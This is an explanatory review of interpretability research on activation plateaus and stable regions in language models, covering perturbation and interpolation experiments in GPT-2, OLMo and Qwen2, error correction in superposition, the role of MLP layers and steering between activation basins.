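# Stable regions in the residual stream of language models: activation plateaus and sharp transitions

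## Perturbing a model's activations, and the first plateaus found in GPT-2

A language model computes many intermediate vectors, called activations, to predict the next word of a text. If a researcher changes one of these vectors slightly while the model is running, the prediction often hardly moves, but past a certain size of change it shifts abruptly. The range over which the prediction hardly moves is an activation plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) inferred from such plateaus, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, that the space of activations divides into "stable regions" with narrow boundaries between them. Many methods for interpreting models change an activation and watch the output, so anyone using them needs to know what it means when the output hardly changes.

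### How a perturbation travels through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token to a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the description most interpretability researchers now use in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which passes each position's vector separately through a row of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into scores called logits, one per vocabulary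 item, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a vector added at the second layer is still part of the sum at the twelfth unless a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about any information in the stream, which persists until another layer deletes it. If an early perturbation has little effect on the output, either later layers have counteracted it or nothing downstream depended on it much. Most of the debate about plateaus is over which explanation is correct.

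GPT-2's use of LayerNorm also affects how people design the experiments. Before each block uses the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling the length of an activation therefore barely changes what the next block receives. The divisor also depends on every entry, so a change along one direction slightly rescales all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes models harder to interpret, and shows that GPT-2 models can work without LayerNorm with a small loss of accuracy.

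Since normalisation leaves activations close to the surface of a sphere, a natural way to perturb one is to rotate it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call this a norm-matched perturbation. For an activation a, an angle θ, and a unit vector u at right angles to a, the perturbed activation is

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · u.

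The length stays fixed and θ alone sets the size of the change.

Plateau experiments use activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual version, which overwrites an activation during one run with one saved from a run on a different input. In plateau experiments, the researcher usually constructs the replacement vector. The remaining layers then run on it as if the model had produced it.

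Researchers commonly measure the effect of a perturbation in two ways. One is the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between a late-layer activation in the perturbed run and the same activation in the clean run. It can detect internal changes that the final conversion to probabilities might hide. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two runs' predictions. For probability distributions P and Q over tokens, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is zero when the predictions agree exactly. For example, if a model gives one token 90% in the clean run and 40% in the perturbed run, and a single alternative takes the rest, the divergence is about 0.55. KL divergence detects changes in confidence even when the top-ranked token stays the same.

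### Why computing in superposition calls for error correction

Researchers looked for plateaus because of a theory about how models store concepts. In this theory, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Each direction represents one concept, such as "this text is in French", and its weight measures how strongly that concept is present. A later layer detects a concept by, in effect, taking the dot product of the activation with a suitable read-off vector.

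A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a model plausibly uses far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, which causes interference between features. If two unit-length feature directions have a dot product of 0.1 and only the first feature is present, reading along the second still gives 0.1 when it should give 0.

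Interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input. A nonlinear read-off also helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. The first can be represented as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, can then recover each feature almost perfectly if the two are rarely present together, whereas any linear read-off leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

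Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it as one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Shi and colleagues note that this would also happen if feature directions were perfectly orthogonal and just not aligned with individual neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the evidence for superposition indirect. They say it comes mainly from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and whose directions are often interpretable.

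In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how networks built from MLP layers can compute with features stored this way, where each feature is either on (1) or off (0). The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious design uses one neuron for each. Their design instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its threshold so that it fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair gives an estimate of that pair's AND. Other active features in those subsets add error, but the error is small when few features are on at a time. With m features, the number of neurons in this design grows roughly as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the obvious design needs about m²/2.

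The answers are slightly wrong, though, and the next layer takes them as input. Hänni and colleagues point out that the error can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled it, for example, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.27 after three layers and 0.81 after four, by which point an absent feature would look present. To remedy this, they insert an extra layer between every two computing layers that only shrinks the error.

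The extra layer removes interference by rounding. It assigns each feature a random set of neurons, and each active feature adds +1 or −1 to the input of every neuron in its set. Without interference, each neuron's input would be a whole number. The layer corrects for interference with a staircase function built from ReLUs, which sends any input within 1/3 of a whole number between −2 and 2 to exactly that number, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 1.2 becomes 1. This can fail if two active features share a neuron or if the interference adds up to more than 1/3, and much of the proof shows that such failures do little harm.

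On the flat steps of the staircase, small deviations vanish. Between the steps, from 1/3 to 2/3, the function has a slope of three, so deviations grow. A network with layers like this should therefore not respond to small changes in its activations, but respond sharply once the changes pass a threshold.

The plateau is wider for random perturbations because the residual stream has many dimensions. GPT-2 small's has 768, so a random direction typically has only about 1/√768, or 4%, of its length along any given feature direction. A random perturbation therefore shifts a very large number of feature readings slightly, and rounding can remove all of the shifts. A perturbation along a single feature direction changes that feature's reading by its full length, so it should cross the threshold at a much smaller size.

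Hänni and colleagues construct a network that uses error correction, but they don't prove that every network computing in superposition must use the same kind. Their results are asymptotic, real features may not be binary or sparse, and they acknowledge that their whole way of looking at the problem "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". The problem of accumulating errors seems to be more general than their solution. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, developed a different construction and also had to prevent this accumulation before they could stack layers to arbitrary depth.

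### The GPT-2 experiment

Stefan Heimersheim, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested the prediction with advice from Jake Mendel, who had helped develop the theory. They presented the results in an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), and asked readers for trivial explanations the two might have missed.

The inputs were 10-token sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream only at the last token position, as it entered the second of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. He measured the KL divergence between the perturbed and clean predictions, as well as L2 distance and cosine similarity at a late layer.

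Heimersheim applied the same random perturbations to two kinds of starting point, real activations that the model had produced from text and random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. One version of the experiment moved each starting point in a straight line, and another rotated it at constant length by up to 180°. The perturbation directions also had to have realistic statistics, because the model was much less sensitive to directions drawn uniformly at random, which would have made them a poor baseline.

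Under rotation, the KL divergence for real activations barely changed until about 40°, while random starting points showed no such plateau. Straight-line perturbations gave the same contrast, with the curves for random starting points rising immediately. Rotating an activation by 40° moves it a distance of 2 · sin 20° ≈ 0.68 times its own length, so the plateau extends to large perturbations.

(The same report compared different directions of perturbation and found some more sensitive than others, a result in which Heimersheim later lost some confidence.)

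*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison of real and random starting points in three much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. It measured how fast a layer's output moves as its input rotates. Across a single layer, this speed did not distinguish real activations from random vectors with matched mean and covariance, as both sat in zones of slow change. Over several layers, however, the output passed through a barrier of fast change on the path from one real activation to another, while random pairs generally shared one slow zone. The height of that barrier separated real pairs from random ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.938 and 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. So a realistic random vector can also sit in a region of slow change, at least on this measure, and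 the GPT-2 finding that only real activations sit on plateaus probably shouldn't be read as a general law.

### Chan's objection

Heimersheim cautioned that the result might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on inputs unlike those it normally encounters, and that this behavior happens to agree with the theory. Lawrence Chan, another of the theory's authors, objected more specifically in the comments on the report that the findings should hold even without superposition, under two conditions.

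One explanation for the plateaus is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary inputs, and correct behaviour isn't very sensitive to small variations in them. Chan's example is an exam question with a few worked examples. Replacing these with other worked examples changes the activations a little, but a model that gets the answer right can't change its prediction much. On this account, plateaus around real activations result from the model's competence. The model has no similar constraint around a random vector, because training never rewarded it for being stable there.

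Chan's other premise is that the model encodes and reads information along particular directions. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to any one of these, so a small random perturbation changes each reading very little. Neither premise involves superposition. Chan concluded that the experiment was mainly a sanity check on the measuring technique. The theory paper claims little more, calling the plateaus "weak evidence" for error correction.

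Heimersheim agreed that the results can't distinguish superposition from its absence. He had been assuming superposition and asking about error correction. But he didn't accept correct behaviour as an explanation, because it describes what the model achieves, not how. He considered three possible explanations. First, the favoured token might lead by too much for the perturbation to displace it, but the change in probabilities would still show up in the KL divergence. Second, the change might survive to the end and be hidden by the final normalisation and conversion to probabilities. He had checked this by perturbing at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between real and random disappeared, which suggests that the layers in between are responsible. Third, and most likely in his view, perturbations might shrink as they pass through the layers when the model starts from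 a realistic activation. The L2 measurements also suggested this. He thought this still required some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory. Any mechanism in which neurons don't respond to inputs below a threshold might be enough.

Heimersheim seems to be right that a mechanism is needed. If a layer takes the dot product of an activation a with a direction r, adding a perturbation v changes the result by r · v, regardless of a. Chan's second premise therefore explains why random perturbations have little effect, but it can't by itself explain why the same perturbations affect real activations less than random activations. That difference has to come from the nonlinear parts of the network. Chan's first premise gives a reason why training would produce such nonlinearities but doesn't specify what they are.

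The objection still holds for superposition, however. "Error correction" in Heimersheim's broad sense is little more than a name for the observation that later layers damp the change. Hänni and colleagues claim more specifically that the damping works feature by feature, so a perturbation along one feature direction should escape it sooner than an equally large perturbation spread over several. Heimersheim measured the GPT-2 plateaus with random directions, so those results can't test this claim. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim investigated it two years later in six larger models.

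## Interpolating between prompts in OLMo and Qwen2, and the effect of model size

The GPT-2 experiment pushed activations in random directions, which showed how far a plateau extends but not what lies beyond it. Janiak and colleagues instead moved in a straight line from one real activation to another. They did this work at LASR Labs, a research programme in London, under Heimersheim's supervision. Their main experiments use five open models: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They presented the results at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In their abstract, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), they describe the experiments as preliminary.

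### The interpolation method

The experiment starts with two prompts, prompt A and prompt B. The researchers run the model on each and record the activation after the first layer at the last token position, which gives two vectors, A and B. They then run the model on prompt A again, replace the activation at that same place with

A + α(B − A),

and let the remaining layers run. At α = 0 the replacement changes nothing, at α = 0.5 it is the average of the two activations, and at α = 1 it is B. They repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

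The output they compare is the residual stream after the last layer, at the last position, just before the model converts it to logits. If F(X) stands for that output when X replaces the activation in a run on prompt A, the distance from the clean run is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

Dividing by d(1) gives the relative distance, which starts at 0 and ends at 1 for every pair of prompts.

L2 distance suits this purpose better than KL divergence. For any smooth model, KL divergence near zero grows with the square of the perturbation, so its curve always starts flat. L2 distance normally grows in proportion to the perturbation, so a flat start means the model is insensitive there. L2 distance is less informative near α = 1, because it measures only how far the output is from prompt A's output. The curve could in principle be flat there while the output is still changing, if that distance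 stays constant.

These runs change only one activation. The earlier positions still hold activations from prompt A, and later attention blocks read from them. If the two prompts share every token except the last, the run at α = 1 is the same as an ordinary run on prompt B, because earlier positions in these models receive no information from later ones. With unrelated prompts, the run at α = 1 combines prompt A's context with prompt B's last token and whatever one layer gathered from prompt B's context, so its output is not what the model would give for prompt B. Janiak and colleagues use both kinds of pair, and their results on size and training come from the unrelated kind.

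The paper measures how abrupt a curve is by its maximum slope. A straight line from 0 to 1 scores 1, the lowest possible score, because the slopes of any curve from 0 to 1 average 1. A curve that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55 covers 0.8 of the change in a tenth of the path, so it scores about 8. Fifty points leave 49 steps, so a curve that never falls can score at most 49, which happens when the whole rise occurs in one step.

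### Similar and dissimilar prompts

Janiak and colleagues first wrote six pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. One of the three dissimilar pairs is "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's top prediction is "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. In Qwen2-0.5B, the relative distance for such pairs is nearly flat at first, jumps, and is nearly flat again up to α = 1. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions follows a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts. Over much of the path, a mixture of "very" and "in" produces nearly the same output as one of them alone.

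For one of the similar pairs, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the relative distance rises in a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one.

The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because dividing by d(1) removes the absolute size of the change. Suppose unrelated prompts typically produce outputs 100 units apart. If the outputs for "mist" and "dust" are 2 units apart, a straight curve means a slow drift inside one region. If they are 60 units apart, the same curve means that the output changes a great deal at a steady rate and neither prompt sits on a plateau. Untrained models also produce nearly straight curves, but from those Janiak and colleagues conclude the opposite, that there are no stable regions. Reporting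 d(1) for each pair would show which interpretation is right for "mist" and "dust".

It's also unclear what kind of similarity matters. Another pair labelled dissimilar ends in "call her" and "call him". The two pronouns are close in meaning, but the model predicts "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. The labels seem to depend more on what comes next in the text than on what the prompts mean.

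Janiak and colleagues also offer some larger-scale evidence, from unrelated ten-token passages of English books. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a maximum slope under 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with a maximum slope over 10 had different last tokens. They take this as quantitative support for a link between stable regions and semantic similarity. But one low-slope pair is "003:006 And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except "the". After one layer, the activation at the last position is the embedding of the last token plus what that layer has added, so two passages ending in the same token probably have activations that are close together. The path between them is then short and may stay near both. The high-slope result is even less informative, since most random pairs of passages end in different tokens.

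Janiak and colleagues note that even the contrast between the hand-written pairs shrinks in the larger Qwen2 models, and suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions for very similar prompts. If so, a large model may have a boundary between "mist" and "dust" where a small one has none. That would be compatible with stable regions, but a general rule that similar prompts share a region would have to specify how similar, and for which model.

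### Model size, training and depth

To test the effect of model size, Janiak and colleagues ran the interpolation on 1,000 pairs of the book passages in all five models. In both families, the median curve became sharper with size and the median of the maximum slopes rose. The median maximum slope is the more reliable measure because it uses each pair's steepest point, wherever that falls, so it can't rise merely because the jumps of different pairs move closer to the same value of α.

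But larger models usually have more layers, which could produce the same trend. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32, which leaves 15 and 31 layers to act on the patched activation. Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) later found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large sharpen as the number of layers between patching and measurement grows. The OLMo comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of parameter count.

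Qwen2 allows a better comparison because its 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, although the 0.5B model has only 24. Those two models differ in width, with residual streams of 1,536 and 3,584 dimensions, and the 7B model's MLP blocks are also about twice as wide. Any sharpening between them must therefore have a cause other than depth. Janiak and colleagues describe the trend across the family but don't discuss this pair separately, and a single pair would be weak evidence for a general effect of size.

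The training experiment avoids the problem, because a model keeps the same number of layers throughout training. Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on saved versions of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B from different points in training. With random initial weights, both models gave curves close to a straight line. The curves sharpened during training, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. So having many layers isn't enough to produce plateaus without trained weights.

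The untrained models also help to rule out a geometric explanation. If two activations have equal length and are at right angles, the midpoint between them is only 71% as long as either. Normalisation mostly removes this difference in length, but the direction still turns twice as fast at the midpoint of a straight path as at its ends. If the output simply followed the normalised activation, this would bend the curve into a slight S with a maximum slope of about 1.3 in this example, far below the slopes over 10 that some pairs reach. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided the problem by rotating from one direction to the other while changing the length separately, and they still found plateaus.

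Janiak and colleagues also checked whether the choice of layer mattered by patching Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer instead of the first. The curves became smoother but still had a clear jump around the middle. The smoothing fits the depth effect, since the later patch leaves 21 layers to act on the activation instead of 27.

The paper mentions similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as "a notable exception", but doesn't explain the exception. *Finding features in transformers*, a 2026 post, found plateaus in Gemma 2-9B in early-layer experiments with norm-matched perturbations, so the exception may not apply to every Gemma model or every way of perturbing one.

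### Two-dimensional slices

There are at least two ways in which training could sharpen the curves. The model could develop more regions, so that more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them, or the boundaries that already exist could become narrower. To look at the second possibility, Janiak and colleagues mapped flat slices of activation space through three real activations, A, B and C. Each point in a slice is

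X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P),

where P is the point on the line through A and B that lies closest to C. Both α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the map extends somewhat beyond the three activations.

The colour of each point comes from three runs. The researchers patch X into a run on prompt A and measure how far the output moves from that prompt's clean output. They repeat this for prompts B and C, then divide each distance by the largest such distance anywhere in the slice. The amount of red is 1 minus the scaled distance for prompt A, and green and blue work the same way for B and C. A pure red point therefore leaves prompt A's output almost unchanged but changes the other two as much as any point in the slice. A point that disrupts all three outputs is dark. Each prompt keeps its own context here, so the maps avoid the hybrid runs of the one-dimensional experiment.

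In OLMo-7B with random weights, the map is a smooth blend of colours. As training proceeds, areas of solid colour appear and the transitions between them narrow. This supports the idea that individual boundaries sharpen, and it shows that the plateaus extend in directions other than the line between two prompts. The maps don't show how many regions there are, because each is a slice of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream through three activations chosen in advance, and the colours show only similarity to those three.

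Finlayson and colleagues later made a related map that doesn't use reference outputs. In OLMo 3 7B, they took spheres that each passed through three natural activations, and coloured each point by how much a block of layers stretches the space around it. Zones of low stretching surrounded the activations and were packed together in one hemisphere. This is independent evidence for something like regions with boundaries, although the maps show stretching across a few middle layers rather than changes in the model's final output.

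### Stable regions and polytopes

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) had already divided activation space into regions in another way, according to which neurons are on or off. A ReLU neuron is off below its threshold and on above it, so each neuron in the first layer cuts the space in two with a flat boundary. Neurons in later layers add cuts that can bend where they meet earlier ones. The resulting pieces are called polytopes. Inside a polytope no neuron switches, so the whole network is a single affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

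Each polytope has a "spline code", a list with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Any path between two polytopes crosses at least as many boundaries as there are entries in which their codes differ. Models such as Qwen2 use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so their polytopes have soft boundaries, but the sign of a neuron's input still roughly indicates whether the neuron is on.

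Within a polytope, the output changes at a constant rate, which may be high, whereas a stable region requires a low rate but allows it to vary. Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are also much larger than polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, they compared the last layer's 4,864 gates, which control how much signal passes through its MLP neurons, at the two ends of the interpolation. Typically, hundreds or thousands of gates had changed sign, although the output curves suggested that the path crossed only one boundary between stable regions.

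They call this count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, since it leaves out the other layers and any gate that switches and then switches back. A more serious problem is that it compares only the endpoints. The input to the last layer changes sharply when the path crosses from one stable region to the other, so many of the gates may switch at that point. Showing that one stable region contains many polytopes would require counting the switches along a plateau.

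Shinkle and Heimersheim came closer to doing this in GPT-2 Large. They counted switches at each step of the interpolation and divided by how far the input to the MLP had moved. The density of switches rose moderately at the boundary between plateaus, consistently across layers, and showed no such rise for pairs without plateaus. So a disproportionate share of the switching happens at the boundary. Plateaus probably still contain many polytopes, given how many neurons these models have, but the evidence for this is less direct than the endpoint count suggests.

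The density result also suggests that stable regions and polytopes are more closely related than Janiak and colleagues imply when they write that polytopes don't correspond to semantic differences. Black and colleagues had found a small correspondence in an image classifier, where polytope boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference grew in later layers and didn't appear in an untrained network. Black and colleagues consider the meaningful unit to be a group of neighbouring polytopes that transform activations in similar ways. A stable region could be such a group whose shared transformation also has little effect on the output.

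### Whether interpolated activations are realistic

A model computes A and B from actual text, but it might never produce the points between them. Heimersheim later raised this as a problem for his own experiments. If the superposition hypothesis is right, only a few features are active at once, perhaps around 100. The possible activations then form thin, intersecting subspaces, and most of the space around them is empty. In a toy example with eight features in three dimensions and exactly two features active at a time, the possible activations lie on planes.

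A mixture of two activations contains the features of both. If A and B have 100 features each and share none, every point between them has 200, so moving from one toward the other leaves the natural range almost immediately. Moving along a feature direction, or a combination of directions already active, would be an exception. Heimersheim concluded that the stable-region experiments should be severely out of distribution, meaning far from anything the model encountered in training, and he found their results more confusing as a result.

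Error correction is one way to resolve this, as he acknowledged. Suppose features are either on or off and a layer rounds them as Hänni and colleagues proposed. On the path from A to B, a feature found only in A has strength 1 − α, and a feature found only in B has strength α. When α is below 1/3, rounding restores the first to 1 and the second to 0, so the unnatural mixture becomes A again. When α is above 2/3, the mixture becomes B. In the middle third, the rounded strengths change three times as fast as α, and a second rounding layer would make them change nine times as fast. Every feature that differs between the prompts would switch around the same point, which would explain why the curves show one jump instead of many.

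This case is idealised, but it shows how plateaus could exist along a path of unrealistic activations. If real models behave similarly, the regions in the slices would describe how the model handles activations it never normally produces, and most of their area might contain no natural activations.

Finlayson and colleagues found some evidence that models bring unrealistic activations back towards the natural range. At many layers, random vectors matched to real activations tended to shrink, whereas real activations tended to grow. At the best layer for each model, this difference separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with scores of 0.965 to 0.997. After the random vectors passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real activations. However, these vectors weren't mixtures of two prompts' activations, and normal growth in length doesn't guarantee that a vector has returned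 to a combination of features that text could produce.

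## How successive layers produce plateaus, and how steering crosses their boundaries

Interpolating between two prompts shows a plateau and a boundary in the model's final output, but it doesn't show which part of the model produces them. Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the source in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. One of their prompt pairs is "The house was big" and "The house was in", which differ only in the last token, like the hand-written pairs of Janiak and colleagues.

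### Locating the plateaus in GPT-2 Large

Shinkle and Heimersheim used spherical interpolation. If a and b are unit vectors pointing along the two activations A and B, and ω is the angle between them, the patched activation points along

[sin((1 − α)ω) · a + sin(αω) · b] / sin ω,

and its length is (1 − α)|A| + α|B|. The direction therefore turns at a constant rate, and the length never dips below that of the shorter activation.

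They also changed the measure of distance. If x is a later activation in the patched run, and x_A and x_B are the same activation at the two ends of the path, the distance ratio is

|x − x_A| / (|x − x_A| + |x − x_B|).

The ratio runs from 0 to 1, like the relative distance that Janiak and colleagues used, but it is equally informative at both ends. If x moves away from x_B in any direction, the ratio falls. It is less reliable in the middle, because every point equally far from x_A and x_B has a ratio of 0.5, however far it lies from the direct path. So Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured how far x moved at each step of the interpolation. The steps were largest at the boundary, which confirms that the activation moves fast there.

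They then patched early and measured at each later layer in turn, and found that every layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. When they measured only at the last layer and moved the patch later, the curves became smoother. With a fixed number of layers between the patch and the measurement, early layers sharpened the curves more than late ones, but plateaus still appeared when the patch was late. So no single layer creates the plateau, and most layers seem to contribute in a similar way.

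### MLPs, attention and LayerNorm

Either type of block could in principle produce the plateaus and jumps. Attention converts scores into weights with a softmax, which levels off at both ends. With two tokens, a score difference of −5 gives the second token 0.7% of the weight, and a difference of +5 gives it 99.3%. If a changing activation moved the difference steadily from −5 to +5, the weight would show a plateau, a jump and another plateau.

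To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one type of block at a time. At every layer, they replaced the block's output with its average over all the interpolation steps, so that it added the same vector whatever the value of α. Any remaining variation had to come from the other type. Freezing attention hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely.

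The result for attention may depend partly on the setup. The experiment changes only the last token's activation, and the change never reaches earlier positions. Prompts as short as "The house was big" also contain few earlier tokens to attend to. Attention could matter more in a long prompt, or in an experiment that perturbs every position.

LayerNorm was another possible cause of the plateaus, since it is also nonlinear and comes before every MLP. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, and the interpolation curves were almost identical to those of the ordinary model. Baroni and colleagues had made this version by dividing activations by a fixed average standard deviation instead of each activation's own. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement, for 600 steps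 in all. The resulting model had a validation loss of 2.638, against 2.624 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and was fine-tuned equally long.

This shows that a model can have plateaus without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still contribute to them in models that have it. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had been trained with LayerNorm, and its MLPs may have learned to do whatever LayerNorm was doing. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that activations become shorter near the boundary, which would make LayerNorm amplify changes there. If an activation is 20% shorter, a small sideways step turns its direction about 25% further. A model trained from scratch without LayerNorm would be a better test.

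### How small effects compound over layers

To study the MLPs at a boundary, Shinkle and Heimersheim computed their Jacobians at each step of the interpolation. A Jacobian is a matrix of the rates at which each output entry changes with each input entry. They measured each Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is large where the MLP is sensitive to its input. The norm peaked at the boundary consistently across layers. However, it includes sensitivity to changes in every input direction, while the path follows only one. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that measuring sensitivity along the path might work better.

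This peak is closely related to the denser neuron switching at boundaries described in the previous section. A ReLU network is affine inside each polytope, so its Jacobian can change only where a neuron switches. The connection is only approximate for GPT-2 because its neurons are smooth, but the two findings still shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found something similar in networks trained to classify, where training stretched the space along the boundaries between classes. A language model is also a classifier in a sense, since it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. Shinkle and Heimersheim take this parallel as a reason to think plateau boundaries separate distinct but related semantic categories.

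Their explanation of the sharpening is that the sensitivities of successive MLPs roughly multiply. A simple function illustrates how this could work, although it is not a model of GPT-2. Let x be an activation's position between prompt A (0) and prompt B (1), and suppose every layer applies

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

The function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and pushes everything else towards the nearer end. A point that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.216 after one layer, 0.120 after two and 0.040 after three. A point that starts at 0.45 takes longer, reaching only 0.336 after three layers and 0.171 after five. At the midpoint, f has a slope of 1.5, so the slope of the whole stack there is 1.5 to the power of the number of layers, which is 3.4 after three layers and 58 after ten.

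Real layers don't need to be nearly so steep. In Qwen2-0.5B, where 23 layers acted on the patched activation, some of the pairs that Janiak and colleagues tested had maximum slopes just over 10. The layers could together produce a slope that steep if each one steepened the curve at the same point by about 10.5%, an effect that would be easy to miss in a single layer.

A plateau in the distance ratio doesn't require any layer to shrink distances the way the toy function does near 0 and 1. An MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so where that output barely changes with the input, a small difference between two activations passes through nearly unchanged. If the layers also push the two prompts' activations further apart, that difference becomes a smaller fraction of the distance between the prompts, and the curve flattens. The final normalisation also divides by the activation's length,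 which further reduces the effect of a difference that hasn't grown with the rest of the stream.

In the error-correction hypothesis, the rounding that Hänni and colleagues proposed removes small deviations, whereas stretching at the boundary only makes them relatively smaller. The distance ratio can't distinguish the two, so comparing absolute step sizes on the plateau from one layer to the next would be more informative.

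### Basins and barriers in larger models

Finlayson and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied larger models with a circular probe, which rotates an activation through a full circle while keeping its length constant. They measured speed, defined as how far the output of a block of layers moves per unit of angle. They call a zone of low speed a basin and a peak in speed between two basins a barrier. In a basin, the layers pack nearby activations together relative to their surroundings. A barrier is essentially the same as the peak in step size that Shinkle and Heimersheim found at plateau boundaries.

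The first attempts used straight lines. Far along a line, the activation's norm becomes very large. A layer that normalises its input then adds nearly the same vector whatever the distance, so the ends of the line were uninformative.

The comparison of natural and random pairs described earlier used circles that pass through both activations in a pair. It included two kinds of synthetic vector. Gaussian vectors are the random draws with matched mean and covariance. Shuffled vectors take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which preserves the spread of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. Natural pairs usually had a barrier between them, but synthetic pairs generally did not.

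Finlayson and colleagues quantified this with 128 fresh pairs of natural activations. They scored each pair by the height of the barrier between its two activations, or 0 if both were in the same basin, and calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random natural pair scores higher than a random synthetic pair, counting ties as half. Against Gaussian vectors, the AUROC was 0.963 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.984 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.938 in Qwen 3 8B. Shuffled vectors were slightly easier to distinguish from natural activations.

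Gaussian vectors share a basin, possibly because they resemble blends of natural activations. Summing the deviations of many natural activations from their mean, then rescaling the sum, gives approximately a Gaussian vector with the same covariance. Such a vector contains a little of each activation, so the layers may not treat it as coming from any particular text.

If each layer contributes only a small part of the barrier, as in GPT-2 Large, that would explain why no such difference appears across a single layer. But the single-layer comparison examined the surroundings of one activation, while the barrier test used circles through two, so the tests differ in more than the number of layers. Repeating the barrier test across one layer, then two, then three would show directly how the barrier builds up.

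In some tests, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the beginning-of-text token because they, like Shinkle and Heimersheim, had seen the effect mainly in the MLPs. Removing the context simplifies the measurement, but the results then describe how layers treat an activation on its own. If a paragraph of text came before the activation, attention could move the barriers or change their height.

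Low speed shows only that activations spread apart less in a region than elsewhere. Calling the region a "basin" implies more, because in physics a basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all end up in the same place. That stronger claim depends on other evidence, such as the finding that synthetic vectors come to behave more like natural ones as they pass through further layers.

### Steering as movement between basins

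Steering adds a chosen direction v, scaled by a strength s, to an activation. Researchers commonly use a contrastive direction, such as the mean activation on Chinese text minus the mean on English text. Choosing s is difficult because steering has no visible effect if s is too small and makes the output incoherent if s is too large. Finlayson and colleagues propose that successful steering carries an activation over a barrier into another basin, and fails when s is too small to reach that basin or large enough to overshoot it. They found such basins for refusing and complying with requests, as well as for languages.

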